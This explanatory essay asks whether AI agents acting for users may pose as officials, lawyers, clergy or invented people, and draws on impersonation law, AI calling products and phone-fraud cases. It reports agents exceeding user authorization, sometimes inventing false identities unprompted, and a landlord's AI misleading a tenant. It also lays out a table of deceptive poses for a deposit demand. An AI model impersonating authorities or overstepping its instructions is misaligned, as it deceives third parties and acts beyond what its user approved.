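# Should AI agents pose as authority figures to persuade other people on a user's behalf?

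## The question and the distinctions it needs

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for somebody, such as sending messages or placing phone calls. An agent that writes to a landlord or phones an insurance company has to present itself as someone, and current language models can imitate a police officer's manner or a lawyer's letter about as easily as they write plain prose. Posing as an authority figure might well get users what they want. Whether an agent should do so is partly a question about AI and partly a much older question about impostors, which courts, churches and the professions had to face long before AI existed.

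Most of the difficulty is in saying what separates acceptable pretending from the unacceptable kind. People pay to see impressionists, and visitors to historic houses happily question a guide who answers as the original owner, so a ban on all pretending would be too broad. But a rule that the agent may say anything its user asks for would allow a caller to tell pensioners that he is from the tax office.

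### Three parties, two of whom agreed to something

The basic terms come from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. The principal is the person an agent acts for, and for a consumer AI product this is usually the user. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Law Institute's definition of agency, which requires the principal and the agent both to agree that the agent will act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". A third party, whose agreement the definition does not require, is anyone the agent deals with who is not its principal and has not agreed to any pretence.

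Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, describe the same three-party relationship for language models and call the third party the "counterparty". The agent talks to the principal, who gives it a task along with private facts and limits, and separately to the counterparty, who never sees the first conversation. In their worked example, the seller of a used car asks $15,000, would accept $12,000, and tells the agent to keep that minimum private. The paper identifies six kinds of failure, including revealing the seller's minimum, giving in under pressure and refusing the seller's own reasonable requests. Lying to the buyer is not one of them, which is reasonable in a study of loyalty, but an agent could therefore get a perfect score even if it had falsely told the buyer that it was a certified mechanic.

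A persona is a name, voice or character that an agent adopts, whether or not it misleads anyone. It means something different to the user than to the person the agent contacts, because that person can't see the user's conversation with the agent. A user who asks an agent to talk like a Victorian judge knows that there is no judge and can end the role-play at any moment. If the user then has the agent send the judge's ruling to a neighbour, the neighbour gets the ruling without the request that explains it.

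### Agents that already call strangers

Companies already offer AI agents that contact other people on a user's behalf. In November 2026 Meta began letting paying subscribers to its assistant Muse, from $20 a month, use it to call US businesses. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) lists competing services: Google's Gemini makes such calls on some Pixel phones, Grok Bot phones businesses and consenting individuals, and Anthropic's Claude can call through outside connectors. Pine AI's agent, which works by phone and email, offers to file formal complaints and push for refunds, which is close to what a tenant with a withheld deposit would want.

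The safeguards these companies advertise mostly protect the user. Gemini's user can follow a live transcript and take over the call. CALL-E, a calling service that plugs into ChatGPT, Muse and other assistants, dials only after the user has approved the exact plan for the call, according to the maker's press release, *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). The restaurant host who answers has not approved anything. Grok Bot's rule for individuals is a partial exception, but agreeing to take a call from an AI system does not mean agreeing to let it lie about who is calling.

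On some services, the third party does get AI disclosure, meaning the agent tells them that they are dealing with an AI system. Gemini opens by introducing itself as an AI assistant and explaining that it is calling for a user, as Oberoi (2026) reports in *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*. Hai Call, a similar service still in testing, follows the same rule and never pretends to be the user, as Foroudian (2026) describes in *Hai AI phone call assistant*. Pine AI's *AI Assistant That Get Things Done* is looser. It says the caller introduces itself "(or the purpose of the call)", which allows for a call in which the person who answers never learns that they are speaking to an AI.

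Users, too, care about who is speaking. In September 2026 Meta was testing a version of Muse that could hand a call to a human in a call centre. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) quotes an employee's account of a tester who learned only after the call that a human had handled it, and who worried about details shared on the assumption that only an AI would handle them. The tester was the principal and had access to the transcript, but could still be wrong about who was talking.

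An agent can also pose as an authority figure without the user asking it to. Zhang and colleagues tested four models, under several configurations, on 286 tasks with explicit limits on what the user had authorised. The agent exceeded those limits in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The typical case is mundane, such as an agent deleting emails when the user only asked which ones she could delete. The benchmark measures overstepping in general and gives no rate for false identities, but its results make it unsafe to assume that a user wanted her agent to say everything it tells a stranger.

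### Four things that look alike

A *named persona* is the mildest of them. For example, a shop might call its support bot "Fred" and give it a cheerful tone and perhaps a cartoon face. The name identifies the bot but doesn't imply that it holds any office or has any skill.

An agent is *speaking for someone* when it says whose wishes it is passing on. "I'm an AI assistant calling for Ms Ortiz" is true if Ms Ortiz sent the agent, and human secretaries have long done the same. It becomes impersonation when the agent claims to be Ms Ortiz, which Hai Call rules out.

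*Playing a character that everyone recognises* involves making a false statement openly. When a man in a white jumpsuit tells a theatre audience that he is Elvis Presley, they know he is performing and play along, and nobody leaves with a false belief about who was on stage.

*Impersonation* means falsely presenting oneself as a particular person or as the holder of an office or qualification. An impersonator can use the same voice and script as a performer, but intends the hearer to believe the claim.

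Real cases do not always fit a single category. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) recounts a North Carolina dispute, first reported by the broadcaster WRAL, in which the landlord was the principal and the tenant was the third party. The tenant, Laura Mack, owed $4,000 in rent. In emails signed "Colony Townhome Apartments", the sender expressed sympathy about a hole in her bathroom ceiling and agreed that she could pay on November 30. Days later, she received an eviction notice. By Mack's account, the leasing office then told her that its AI agent, Olivia, had written the emails and granted the extension by mistake. The complex had announced Olivia to residents the previous December, and Olivia's messages normally carry an AI label, but these did not. Mack has gone to court to reverse the eviction.

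It is hard to call Olivia an impersonator on those facts, because the agent did work for the complex and signed with the complex's name. But Mack still believed that a person in the office had looked at her situation and made a decision. "All my information was in there and it mentioned my bathroom," she told WRAL. So an agent can badly mislead a third party without claiming a position it doesn't hold, and avoiding impersonation is not enough to make it honest.

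### Where an authority claim gets its force

An authority claim is a statement that the speaker holds a position that gives others reason to obey or believe them. The positions relevant here influence people in three ways.

People obey officials mainly because officials can punish them, so trust matters little. A landlord may think a housing inspector ignorant and rude and still comply, because the inspector can fine the landlord or close the building.

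Experts such as lawyers and doctors are persuasive because they know things the hearer cannot easily judge. If a lawyer writes to a landlord, "You would lose this in court," that is evidence, and a sensible landlord should lower his estimate of winning, even though the same words from an angry tenant would be bluster. False claims of expertise do harm by leading a reasonable person to change their beliefs without any real evidence.

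Priests, psychics and spirits have sacred or supernatural standing. They persuade because the hearer believes they are connected to God or the dead, and their influence bears on guilt, duty and grief more than on fines or odds. This kind of authority is also the hardest to check. A landlord can call the housing department, look up a lawyer's licence, or ask his priest whether he sent a letter, but he can't verify a message presented as coming from his late mother.

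The kinds of authority overlap in practice. A lawyer's letter may contain good legal reasoning, but it usually also hints at a lawsuit, which threatens the recipient with expense and trouble. An agent can also imply authority without stating it, for example by putting a crest at the top of the page and a case number in the subject line.

### Two tests

Two questions separate harmless false claims from the others reasonably well. (If the agent really does write for a law firm, saying so is only speaking for someone.) The first, the *belief test*, is whether the third party would believe the claim. The second, the *decision test*, is whether that belief would change what the third party does. In legal terms, the decision test covers both materiality and reliance. A false statement is material if it could change what the hearer decides, and reliance is acting on a statement because one believes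 it.

A fake health inspector meets both conditions. He tells a restaurant owner that he is from the health department and wants to see the kitchen. She lets him in only because she believes him.

The stage Elvis does not meet the belief test, because nobody thinks he is the real Elvis. The decision test alone would have given an odd result, since anyone who did believe that Elvis was alive and singing in a casino would do many things differently. Much ordinary haggling also fails the belief test. "I can't go a dollar higher" is often puffery, meaning exaggeration or bluffing that the hearer is expected to discount. But the answer depends on the setting as much as the act. If the same impersonator phoned a lonely fan and asked for money, the fan might well believe him. Fraudsters have convinced people that they were talking to film stars.

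A bot called Fred is the reverse of the Elvis case. A customer may believe that the bot's name is Fred, but she would ask for the same refund if it were Alice. "Fred" in a chat window can also imply that a human being is typing, and that claim has to be tested separately. There is some evidence that it is material. TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026) reports that businesses began hanging up when they realised they were talking to Muse, and that Meta tried human callers for that reason, but it gives no count of the hang-ups. CALL-E's sales pitch describes a similar case, in which a restaurant host notices the machine's bad timing and ends the call. It offers an agent that handles pauses and interruptions as a person would. If people hang up on machines, disclosure will make some calls fail, and a company that wants its calls to succeed has a reason to make the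 machine harder to notice.

Both tests depend on who is listening, since a small child might believe that the stage Elvis is the real one. An agent also has to apply the tests in advance, to a stranger it knows only through a few emails, and Mack's case suggests that it should not count on that stranger being sceptical. Correct details about her own home persuaded her, and an agent with access to its user's files has many such details.

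### The deposit

A tenant who has moved out of a flat might ask an AI agent to get back an $1,800 security deposit that the landlord has kept. The tenant sincerely believes that the money is due.

The tenant has rules to point to, because US state laws tightly regulate security deposits, as *Tenant Insecurity* (NCLC, 2026) notes. Tenants have also begun to use AI against landlords with some success. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Londoner who faced a rent rise of £17.92 a month. He gathered the rents of similar flats and had an AI model draft his challenge, which he argued in his own name. The tribunal rejected the rise and cut his existing rent by about $279 a month.

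The deposit agent could do likewise. It could also sign the message in other ways:

| Sender the landlord sees | What the message might say | Source of its force |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant's AI assistant | The tenant moved out, the $1,800 is due, and here is the rule | The facts and the law |
| The city housing department | The department has opened a file on the building | Power to punish |
| A lawyer | She has read the lease and expects the tenant to win | Knowledge, with a lawsuit behind it |
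| The landlord's priest | Keeping the money is a sin | Sacred standing |
| The landlord's dead mother | She can see what he is doing and is ashamed of him | Supernatural standing, and grief |
| Several former tenants | He kept their deposits too, and they will say so in public | Numbers |

The sum and the grievance are the same in every row, and so is the tenant's consent if they asked for the pose. The landlord can judge who sent the message only by the name at the bottom and whatever he can check.

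The rows differ in whose authority the agent borrows. The priest is a particular man whom the landlord knows, and he is unaware that a message was sent in his name. The lawyer may be invented, but the agent is still claiming a real qualification. It is unclear whether the message from the mother meets the belief test, because one landlord would delete it in disgust, while another, recently bereaved and inclined to believe in messages from the dead, might lose sleep over it.

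The former tenants fit the definitions worst. They hold no office and have no special knowledge, and if the agent invented them, then strictly speaking it has not impersonated any particular person. They are persuasive because they seem independent of one another. A landlord who could ignore one complaint may well pay after receiving five, and he cannot tell that all five came from the same agent.

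## Posing as a government official: what the law forbids

Lawmakers have dealt more directly with the message signed "Housing Department" than with any other pose open to the deposit agent. The main federal offence in the United States is 18 U.S.C. § 912. It covers only federal offices, so a fake letter from a city's housing department falls outside it. It is still the best place to start, because federal judges have spent decades deciding what counts as posing as an official. Changing the letterhead from the city's department to the federal one would also bring the sender within the statute.

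### The federal offence

A person commits the offence by falsely claiming to be a federal officer or employee and then either acting the part or using the pretence to demand or obtain "any money, paper, document, or thing of value". Courts treat these as separate crimes, called here the *acting offence* and the *demand offence*. Either can bring a fine, up to three years in prison, or both. An impostor who demands $1,800 and gets nothing has still committed the demand offence.

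The false claim can be indirect. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Tomsha-Miguel* (2014), the defendant ran a small tax business and had a client in a dispute with the Internal Revenue Service. She asked a congressman's office for help, and the office faxed her a privacy form for the client to fill in. Instead of returning it, she photocopied its letterhead onto a letter describing the progress of the client's case and signed it "William G. Darton", an aide who did not exist. She then faxed the letter to the client, apparently to calm his worries. When he asked the congressman's office about it, the office called the FBI. A jury convicted her, and she got a year's probation and 50 hours of community service.

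The crime lies in claiming a federal position, so it did not matter that Darton did not exist. One of the three appeal judges, William Fletcher, would still have acquitted Tomsha-Miguel because, in his view, she had pretended to *receive* a letter from Darton, not to *be* Darton. His objection doesn't apply to an AI agent that emails the landlord as a federal housing official. An agent that writes as the tenant's assistant and attaches a forged letter from such an official has done roughly what Tomsha-Miguel did, and the majority's reading covers that too.

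The acting offence requires some act in the assumed role, beyond the claim itself. Most appeals courts accept any overt act consistent with that role, according to the Ninth Circuit. In one case the defendant had signed into a federal penitentiary as a deputy attorney general. In Tomsha-Miguel's, sending the fax was enough. The courts want to exclude "mere bravado", such as a man in a bar who says he is in the Secret Service and does nothing more. A letter telling a landlord that the department has opened a file on his building goes well beyond bravado.

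Some judges have read the demand offence more narrowly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Element Issue -- 18 USC 912 -- "Acting Under Authority"* describes two trial-court rulings from the 1960s, one about cashing personal cheques and one about getting personal credit. The judges found no offence in either, because the impostor must also claim to be collecting for the government or with its authorisation. On that reading, the agent's wording matters a lot. An agent that writes "This agency orders you to repay the deposit" is claiming federal authority for the demand. It makes no such claim if it writes "The tenant works for the federal housing agency and would like the deposit back", though this might frighten the landlord nearly as much. Other courts don't have to follow the two rulings, so it would be unwise to rely on them.

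### Deceit without a financial loss

Until 1948 the government also had to show that the impostor acted "with intent to defraud", which sounds like an intent to take somebody's money or property. The U.S. Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Lepowitch* (1943) that the phrase required much less. The indictment accused the defendants of posing as FBI officers to find out where somebody was. The trial judge thought this "highly reprehensible" but outside the statute, and threw out the charge.

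Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Supreme Court, reinstated it. Black said it was enough that the defendants had used deceit to push a person into "some course he would not have pursued but for the deceitful conduct", even if the information they wanted was worthless to the person who gave it. He relied on an earlier ruling that the law exists to protect the good name of government service, which an impostor can damage without taking any money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *False Personation* lists this purpose alongside protecting innocent people from fraud.

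Black's formula is close to the decision test, but it depends on what the impostor was trying to achieve, so the sender is not cleared just because the landlord disbelieves the letter and keeps the money. It also means that, although the tenant has a good case against the landlord, the agency whose name the agent used has its own grievance, and the tenant cannot consent on the agency's behalf.

Congress rewrote the section in 1948 and left out the words about intent to defraud. The only explanation is an official note that the words were "meaningless in view of" the *Lepowitch* case. Judges have disagreed ever since about whether Congress dropped the requirement altogether or only removed a phrase that added nothing.

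The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that now covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, called the note "cryptic" in *Honea v. United States* (1965). It still required intent to defraud for the demand offence, and took that to mean "an intent to wrongfully deprive another of property". In 1972 it also required this intent for the acting offence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Element Issue -- 18 USC 912 -- Intent To Defraud*. Most other appeals courts disagree. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, counted five that agreed with it when it refused to let Tomsha-Miguel argue that she had not intended fraud.

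A tenant who sincerely believes that the landlord owes them $1,800 is not trying to deprive him of anything *wrongfully*. If they used a fake federal letter, they might therefore have a defence to the demand offence in Texas, but probably not in California.

The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Jeremy Wade* (2020) shows how little a harmless motive counts for elsewhere. Wade wanted a date with a woman he had known slightly in high school. He went to her house wearing a badge around his neck and a holstered gun, and she opened the door because she took him for a law enforcement officer. He asked her about a suspect he had made up and fetched a mug shot from his car. About a week later, he left a business card in her mailbox identifying him as a special agent of the Drug Enforcement Administration. On the back, he invited her to get in touch about the suspect or, "most importantly", to let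 him take her out, and she went to the police.

Wade's lawyer called him a hopeless romantic, not a criminal. The court replied, "Those roles need not be mutually exclusive." Whatever his reasons, Wade had tried to get a woman who lived alone to open her door to an armed man and answer his questions, which she probably would not have done if he hadn't posed as a government official.

The judges didn't require separate proof of an intent to defraud, but they still used Black's formula to distinguish crimes from boasts. In one of their earlier cases, a man had posed as a US marshal so that a cinema audience would put up with his threatening behaviour. In another, a lodger told the owner of a boarding house that he was a "Federal tax man" and an FBI agent, and she let him carry a gun around the house. Both men wanted other people to tolerate something they would normally have objected to, and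 neither was after money.

The court did require one mental element, which is that the impostor knows he is not an official. Nobody doubted that Wade knew this. The requirement matters much more when software makes the claim and the user may not have seen it.

### Why a lie about a medal is different

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez falsely introduced himself at a meeting of a California water board as a retired marine who had received the Congressional Medal of Honor, the highest US award for valour in combat. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals, but the Supreme Court struck the Act down by six votes to three in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). The ruling raises the question of why the Constitution doesn't also protect people who pose as federal officials from prosecution under § 912.

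Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the six, held that the First Amendment has no general exception for false statements. The Stolen Valor Act applied to a lie told at any time, in any place and to any person, whether or not the liar stood to gain. If Congress could forbid that, Kennedy saw no clear limit to the other subjects on which it could make lying a crime. Alvarez seems to have wanted only respect, but people thought him a phony even before the FBI looked into his claims, and once the lie was public he faced ridicule online and a call to resign. Kennedy took this as a sign that the truth could counter such lies without prosecution.

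Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed with the result on narrower grounds. He noted that false statements can do some good, such as sparing people embarrassment or comforting the sick. He accepted that many laws punish lying, but found that they are usually limited to the lies most likely to hurt someone. Fraud, for example, typically requires a material false statement, a victim who relied on it, and an actual injury. The Stolen Valor Act had no such limits, so in principle it covered bragging in a bar and lies within a family.

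Both opinions distinguished § 912 from the Stolen Valor Act. Kennedy reasoned that a ban on posing as an official protects the workings of government, "quite apart from merely restricting false speech". Breyer observed that such laws typically target acts of impersonation more than mere words and, citing *Lepowitch*, that they may require someone to have been deceived into acting differently. The dissenters, who would have upheld the Stolen Valor Act, also accepted § 912.

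The Ninth Circuit gave these remarks great weight when Tomsha-Miguel argued that her letter was free speech. She also warned that § 912 would catch political parodies, plays and students' mock governments. The court answered that the statute covers only acts meant to deceive, which excludes her examples for much the same reason that the stage Elvis is harmless.

Alvarez's listeners may well have believed him at first, but it is hard to name anything that he got them to do. A landlord who thinks the housing department is after him may pay up by Friday. Kennedy's remedy would not work as well for him, either. Alvarez lied in a public meeting, where sceptics could compare notes, whereas the agent's letter goes to one man, who may be too worried to ring the department and ask. (Tomsha-Miguel's client did ask, which is how she was found out.)

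Congress responded to the ruling with a narrower law against false claims about military service made to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit, according to *United States v. Alvarez*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University. So falsely claiming a medal could still be risky if the agent did it to pressure a landlord into returning a deposit.

### City officials and the FTC's rule

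Section 912 doesn't cover a city housing department, and state law may not either. A Virginia statute quoted in *United States v. Douglas Chappell* makes it a crime to pretend to be a sheriff, police officer, marshal or "other peace officer". It is stricter than § 912 in one way, because the impostor need not act on the pretence. Chappell got six months' probation, 40 hours of community service and a $250 fine. But a housing inspector is not normally a peace officer, so this law would not cover the deposit letter.

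A civil rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, comes closer. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) and in force since April 1, 2024, forbids impersonating governments and businesses. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* includes state, local and tribal bodies in "government," so the rule covers the city's housing department. The Code's *Impersonation of government prohibited* (2024) forbids anyone to "materially and falsely pose as, directly or by implication," a government body or officer, and also bans false claims of affiliation or endorsement. "By implication" would cover an agent that never wrote "I am an inspector" but put a city crest on its email. The FTC's examples of banned conduct include physical mail with government seals.

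It is less certain that the rule covers one tenant's letter. The impersonation must be "in or affecting commerce", and it counts as material only if it is likely to affect someone's "choice of, or conduct regarding, goods or services". Renting out a flat is plausibly a service, and returning the deposit is part of providing it. But the FTC wrote the rule mainly to address scams against consumers and small firms, and here the consumer would be sending the fake letter.

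In practice, the FTC is unlikely to pursue a single tenant over $1,800. It wanted the rule because a Supreme Court decision had limited its power to recover money for victims, and because breaking a rule can bring civil penalties. A company whose agents sent thousands of such letters would be a much more likely target.

The rule does not cover posing as a private individual. On March 1, 2024, the day the final rule was published, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) proposed adding individuals, and that December the FTC announced a hearing on the proposal. Progress since then has been slow. The FTC now describes the previous administration's rulemaking as "overactive" and prefers to enforce existing law. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists the impersonation rule among its current projects, but the latest step concerns platforms that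 promote impersonation scams. In September 2026 the FTC (2026) asked the public whether to update the rule to deal with them. According to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026), this was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a very early stage, and it focused on companies that profit from scammers' advertising.

As of December 2026, the extension of the rule to impersonation of individuals is still a proposal. The current rule would not cover a message sent in the name of the landlord's dead mother, even if it upset him.

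### Who answers for the software

These laws grew up around human impostors, and with an AI agent it may be that no human being wrote the false claim or even read it before it went out. There are three candidates for blame. One is the user. Another is the deployer, the company that offers the agent as a product, and the third is the developer, the company that trained the underlying model. (The same company can be both deployer and developer.)

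The easiest case is a tenant who tells the agent to write to the landlord as a federal housing official. The tenant knows the claim is false and wants the landlord to act on it. Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through an innocent go-between, such as sending poisoned chocolates by an unsuspecting courier. An AI agent fits the courier's role fairly well, since no court could send it to prison. There seems to be little reason to treat the tenant more leniently for instructing the agent than for writing the letter personally.

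Approving a draft would probably have the same effect. A CALL-E user who approves a call plan that includes a fake official can't easily claim later that they didn't know about it.

If a tenant said only "get my money back" and the agent invented the federal official by itself, as agents sometimes do with false identities, the tenant did not know about the pretence and so lacks the knowledge that the Seventh Circuit requires. The deployer and the developer may not have known about the letter either. There might therefore be nobody to convict, even though sending the letter would be a federal crime if a person had done it knowingly.

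A second letter could be charged separately, though, as Wade's two visits were. If the tenant finds the first letter in the sent folder and then lets the agent send a reminder in the same official's name, ignorance no longer excuses the reminder. Avoiding the sent folder is also risky, because courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

A person can be liable in civil law without being guilty of a crime. Under ordinary agency law, a principal may have to pay for false statements that an agent makes in the course of the job, even ones the principal never authorised. For example, a house seller can be liable because the estate agent lied about the roof. It is not settled whether software can be an agent in this sense, since the usual definition requires the agent to agree to the arrangement. If the software is instead treated as a tool, like a word processor, the letter looks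 like the tenant's own. The tenant's better argument is probably that fraud requires an intent to deceive, and that asking for one's money back shows no such intent.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) also bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A deployer would normally be covered as either a developer or a user. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author called it a "simple but powerful guardrail". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls it "narrow but targeted".

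In the landlord's case, the law firm's description seems more accurate. AB 316 removes a defence without creating a new right to sue. He would still need a claim under some other law, such as California's general rule that people are responsible for harm caused by a lack of ordinary care, which the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) sets out as background. Defendants can also still dispute causation and foreseeability. A developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen a deposit request turning into a letter from a fake official. That argument would have been more convincing a few years ago, but a company that knows of results like those of Zhang and colleagues should expect some overstepping, even if it can't predict its form.

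The FTC has considered regulating suppliers more directly. Its original proposal for the impersonation rule banned providing others with the means to impersonate. Several commenters objected that it was unclear when the FTC would apply the ban, and some wanted it limited to suppliers who knew about the impersonation. The FTC left the ban out of the final rule and instead asked for comments on a version covering firms that "know or have reason to know" that someone is using their product to harm consumers through impersonation. It gave AI platforms as an example. Under that standard, a developer that had received a hundred complaints about fake housing officials would be liable, while one hearing of its first case probably would not. This version, too, is still a proposal.

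The existing ban on posing as a government body does not mention knowledge. The FTC could therefore argue that a deployer whose own system writes and sends the letter is posing as the department. The argument would be weaker against a developer that only licensed its model to the deployer.

Suppose the landlord pays the $1,800 and then learns that the letter was fake. To win a fraud case, he would typically have to show an injury, and if he owed the money, he has only paid a debt. He may have a lawyer's bill or some distress to point to, but little else. His case is far better if the tenant had wrecked the kitchen and the landlord was entitled to keep the money. Under § 912, at least outside the Fifth Circuit, a tenant who knowingly used a federal letterhead could go to prison even if the landlord owed the full amount.

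## Phone fraud by false police and officials

People who pose as officials to get money usually do it by phone. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), a public notice of September 17, reports nearly 61,000 complaints about such scams between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion. The deposit agent has a better motive than these callers, but its fake housing official would influence the landlord in much the same way. The frauds also give some idea of how widespread impersonation affects the reputation of government service, which § 912 exists to protect.

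### How the calls work on people

In most of the complaints, a supposed officer tells the victim that they have committed a crime or are connected to one, and threatens arrest unless they pay to clear the charge or to help the investigation. Scammers can fake the caller ID to show the agency's real number, and they may use the name of a real employee.

The threat gives the victim a reason to pay, and the urgent tone leaves little time to question why the police would want prepaid cards. The caller also isolates the victim from anyone who might question it by refusing to leave messages with anyone else, staying on the line until the scam is over, and warning the victim not to tell family, the bank or the police.

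The FBI gives separate figures for several versions of the story. Dividing the losses by the complaints gives a rough average for each:

| What the caller says | Complaints | Losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's passport or licence is expiring | 496 | $348,000 | $700 |
| The victim missed jury duty or a court date | 6,833 | $36 million | $5,300 |
| A doctor's medical licence is expiring or linked to a crime | 3,322 | $37 million | $11,100 |
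| Foreign police or diplomats are after the victim | 1,809 | $140 million | $77,400 |
| All versions | 61,000 | $1.6 billion | $26,200 |

Victims tend to lose more money to the more frightening stories. An expiring passport is a nuisance, but callers posing as foreign police threaten extradition, and some wear fake uniforms and sit in mock government offices. However, callers choose different victims for different stories, and a few very large losses can raise an average, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to fear.

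### What complaints can and cannot show

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 32,424 complaints about government impersonation to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, with losses of $797.9 million. There were about 17,300 in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026). If the September notice uses the same category, the center received about 28,500 more in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 4,100 a month, compared with 2,700 a month in 2025.

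These are counts of complaints, and the number of victims could be quite different because some people file twice and many never file. The FBI also gives each complaint only one crime type, so a case involving both a fake officer and a fake computer technician might appear under either heading. Nobody counts the calls that fail, so the figures don't show how many calls a scammer needs to find one person who pays.

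The complaints are more useful for comparing groups. FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025* quotes an FBI agent, Ronald Miller, who said that call centres use this pose on older people because "most people respect law enforcement from that generation". People aged 60 or over filed 27% of the government-impersonation complaints and bore 52% of the losses. For all crimes reported to IC3, their shares were 20% and 37%. The higher shares for government impersonation give Miller's explanation some support, because the larger savings that older people often have should increase their losses from other frauds too. They could also mean that scammers ring more older people with this story.

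### Why a voice is enough

Someone posing as an officer in person needs props. Jeremy Wade, the man who posed as a drug agent to get a date, brought a badge, a gun and a mug shot. A phone caller just has to state a title, and the person who answers can judge it only by the caller's voice, the number on the screen and what the caller seems to know. The claim is also ordinary, since police officers and doctors do call people. And a caller can notice hesitation and respond to it, which the writer of a letter can't do.

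Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes a study by Charles Hofling and colleagues in which a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. None of them had met him. He asked each nurse to find a drug called Astroten and give 20 mg to a patient, Mr Jones, although the label set a daily maximum of 10 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Hospital rules did not allow nurses to give medicine on a telephone order, and Astroten was not on the ward's stock list.

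Twenty-one of the 22 nurses went to give the drug, a harmless placebo, but a hidden observer stopped them. Only one nurse questioned who Dr Smith was. The researchers also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse.

The study doesn't show that fake doctors succeed 95% of the time. About half of the nurses who complied had not noticed the overdose, so they may have been more careless than obedient. The others assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. Doctors at the hospital often gave orders by phone, regardless of the rules, and became annoyed with nurses who refused. The study also had no comparison call, such as one from a man claiming to be a porter, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the title. The 33 who predicted that they would refuse were different people, mostly students, and they didn't have an impatient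 doctor on the phone when they answered.

Later results vary a lot. In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with an order for too much Valium, and only two prepared to give it. This time the caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, the drug was familiar, and the nurses could consult colleagues. The researchers changed all three at once, so nobody knows which mattered. In a 2020 simulation, 24 of 48 children's resuscitation teams followed an incorrect drug order from a senior doctor who was in on the experiment. Like Hofling's nurses, the landlord has never met the official, but like Rank and Jacobson's, he can probably ask somebody first.

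The Kentucky Court of Appeals decision in *McDonald's Corporation v. Ogborn* (2009) describes how a man posing as a police officer called American fast-food restaurants between 1994 and 2004 and persuaded people to carry out strip searches and even sexual assaults. He succeeded more than 30 times at McDonald's restaurants alone.

On April 9, 2004, the caller rang the McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky. He was using a pay phone in Florida, more than 600 miles away, according to WHAS11's *The highly publicized strip-search hoax that stunned a Kentucky community*. He told an assistant manager, Donna Summers, that he was investigating a theft, and gave a description that she thought fitted Louise Ogborn, an 18-year-old employee. He said Ogborn could be searched either in the office or at the police station after an arrest. Summers searched her and took away her clothes and phone. The caller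 later had Summers bring in her fiancé to guard Ogborn, and the fiancé sexually assaulted Ogborn while following the caller's instructions. The hoax lasted more than three hours.

Two other employees spoke to the caller. A cook told Summers the situation was unacceptable, but then went back to work. Later, a maintenance man and several colleagues recognised the call as a fraud, and it ended. Neither man had heard the earlier part of the call, which fits the idea that isolation and a long build-up help the impostor, though two people are too few to prove it.

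Ogborn objected throughout, but the caller had deceived her manager, who had real power over her. A false official can therefore badly hurt someone who never believed him or never had the chance to decide. If the deposit agent frightened the landlord with a fake inspection, the landlord might take it out on the tenants who still live in the building.

The experts in the lawsuit agreed that a strong instinct to obey perceived authority explained the events. The restaurant's staff had also been trained to cooperate with the police, and nobody had warned them about the hoaxes, although the company's lawyers knew of them. The jury found McDonald's liable to both women. Like the FBI's figures, the case doesn't show how often people obey a voice that claims authority, because the court had no count of the restaurants that hung up. The caller's account is also missing. Prosecutors charged David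 Stewart, a Florida security guard, but he was acquitted.

### What AI adds

In mid-June 2025 somebody opened an account in the name of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The impostor used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025). The impostor left two of them voicemails. Free Malaysia Today's *Rubio impersonator used AI in calls to foreign ministers* (2025) reports that the department thought the impostor probably wanted access to information or accounts.

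The impersonation of Marco Rubio doesn't seem to have worked. An official quoted in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". The case shows that an impostor could reach very senior people with a copied voice, but not that the copy fooled them.

That December, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traced similar messages back to at least 2023. The impostors typically opened with a subject the target knew well and quickly moved the conversation to an encrypted app, where they asked for things such as passport copies, money transfers or an introduction to someone else. The FBI warned that AI-generated content is often hard to identify. In a September 2026 notice, it added that scammers now use AI to appear as officials on video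 calls.

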